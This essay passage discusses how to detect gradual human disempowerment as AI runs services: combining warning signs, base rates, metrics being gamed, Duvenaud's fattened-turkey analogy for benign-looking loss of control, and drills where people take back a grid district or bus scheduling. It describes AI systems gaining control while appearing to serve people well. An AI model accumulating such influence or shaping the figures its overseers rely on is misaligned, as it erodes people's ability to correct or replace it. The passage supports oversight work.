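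Both tests are flawed because everyone already knows how these schemes ended. A fair test would also check how many automated systems that turned out well had the same signs. Tax offices process millions of returns by computer with far less trouble, and some of their regulators probably also rely heavily on the tax offices' own figures.

### Why one measure is not enough

False alarms are a serious problem when most systems are healthy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 automated systems are drifting, and a particular sign appears in 80% of the drifting systems and 20% of the healthy ones. An inspector will find the sign in 40 drifting systems and 190 healthy ones, so only about one in six systems with the sign is drifting.

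Now suppose the inspector waits until three such signs appear together, and the signs occur independently. All three will appear in about 26 of the drifting systems (50 × 0.8³) and 8 of the healthy ones (950 × 0.2³), so about three-quarters of the systems flagged this way are drifting. But the inspector misses almost half of the drifting systems. It would be reasonable to treat one sign as a reason to look more closely, and several as a reason to intervene.

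Real signs are not independent, so combining them would help less than if they were. An ordinary construction boom could lead a utility to consume more of its own output, depend more on loans and rely more on its own forecasts. Signs with different causes are more informative together. If a utility keeps growing after demand falls, and regulators have also stopped checking its forecasts, a boom explains the growth but not the lack of checks.

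People can also manipulate a measure once something depends on it. An agency that wants fewer successful appeals can settle the strongest cases before anyone rules on them, as the Australian department did with Masterton's debt. A government that has to keep its laws short can move the details into software. Duvenaud expects this problem to become much worse. He told 80,000 Hours that if people tracked the share of GDP going to humans, there could be a fight over who counts as human, with mixtures of people and AI claiming a share. The measured human share might then look healthy even if most of it went to machines.

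Prosperity can hide a loss of influence because the prosperity is often real. Duvenaud compares people in relative disempowerment to a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. Each meal seems to confirm that the farmer is on the turkey's side, but he is fattening it to eat. Good treatment is therefore weak evidence about who has control. That isn't a reason to distrust every improvement, since most good services have no such plan behind them.

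Duvenaud also gave an example of an ambiguous measure. If sexually transmitted diseases became much rarer, the cause might be better treatments, or people becoming isolated and no longer meeting one another. To find out which, an investigator would have to talk to people about how their lives had changed. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly recommends combining figures on AI use with interviews.

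Trends are usually easier to interpret than levels. If outsiders check 40% of the figures a regulator uses, it is hard to say whether that is enough, but if they checked 80% five years ago, someone should find out why the number fell. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests using methods similar to time-series forecasting, or studies that follow the same systems for years, because each loss of control may be too small to notice alone. Such studies have to start before AI runs a service, because nobody can go back later and measure how well people ran it.

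### Practising a withdrawal

Most of these measures rely on documents and figures that the operator could shape. Having people try to work without a system is a more direct test of whether they can. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and that they keep the expertise and institutions they would need. An assessment on paper may be too optimistic, though, because managers can list staff as trained who haven't done the work for years.

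Some organisations already practise for the loss of equipment they depend on. Grid operators test power stations that can start without outside electricity, which they would need after a complete blackout. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, after almost a decade, partly because an enemy might interfere with satellite navigation. Sharma and colleagues cite the same skill as one that people can lose without being disempowered. That is true for a driver with a phone, but a navy has to consider who could disable the satellites it relies on.

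An AI-run electricity company could hand one district to human operators for a weekend each year. It would record how long the handover took, how many homes lost power, what the weekend cost and how many operators had done it before. If the handover took two hours in the first year and nine in the fifth, people would be losing the ability to run the grid, even if customers had noticed nothing. The regulator should choose the district and give little notice, because the company could prepare for a date it knew in advance.

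Customers could also practise leaving. A city might run its buses for a month without the AI company that normally schedules them, using its own staff or another supplier. This would test the contract as well as the technology. While it could still negotiate, the city might discover that it had no right to its own passenger data, or that leaving would cost more than its transport budget. Someone with legal authority should also have to give the order to stop the system, since a company's engineers may be able to stop it even when no official has the power or courage to do so.

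Drills cost money and can be dangerous. Nobody should switch off a hospital's life-support systems or a city's water as a test, so people would have to practise on a small part of the service or in a simulation. A failed drill doesn't prove drift, because people depend completely on many services that treat them well.

Passing a test of whether an agency can return to manual work proves little about whether its automated system serves people. Robodebt would have passed easily at any time, since the department could go back to checking debts by hand. But someone had to read the tribunal's decisions to learn that it should.
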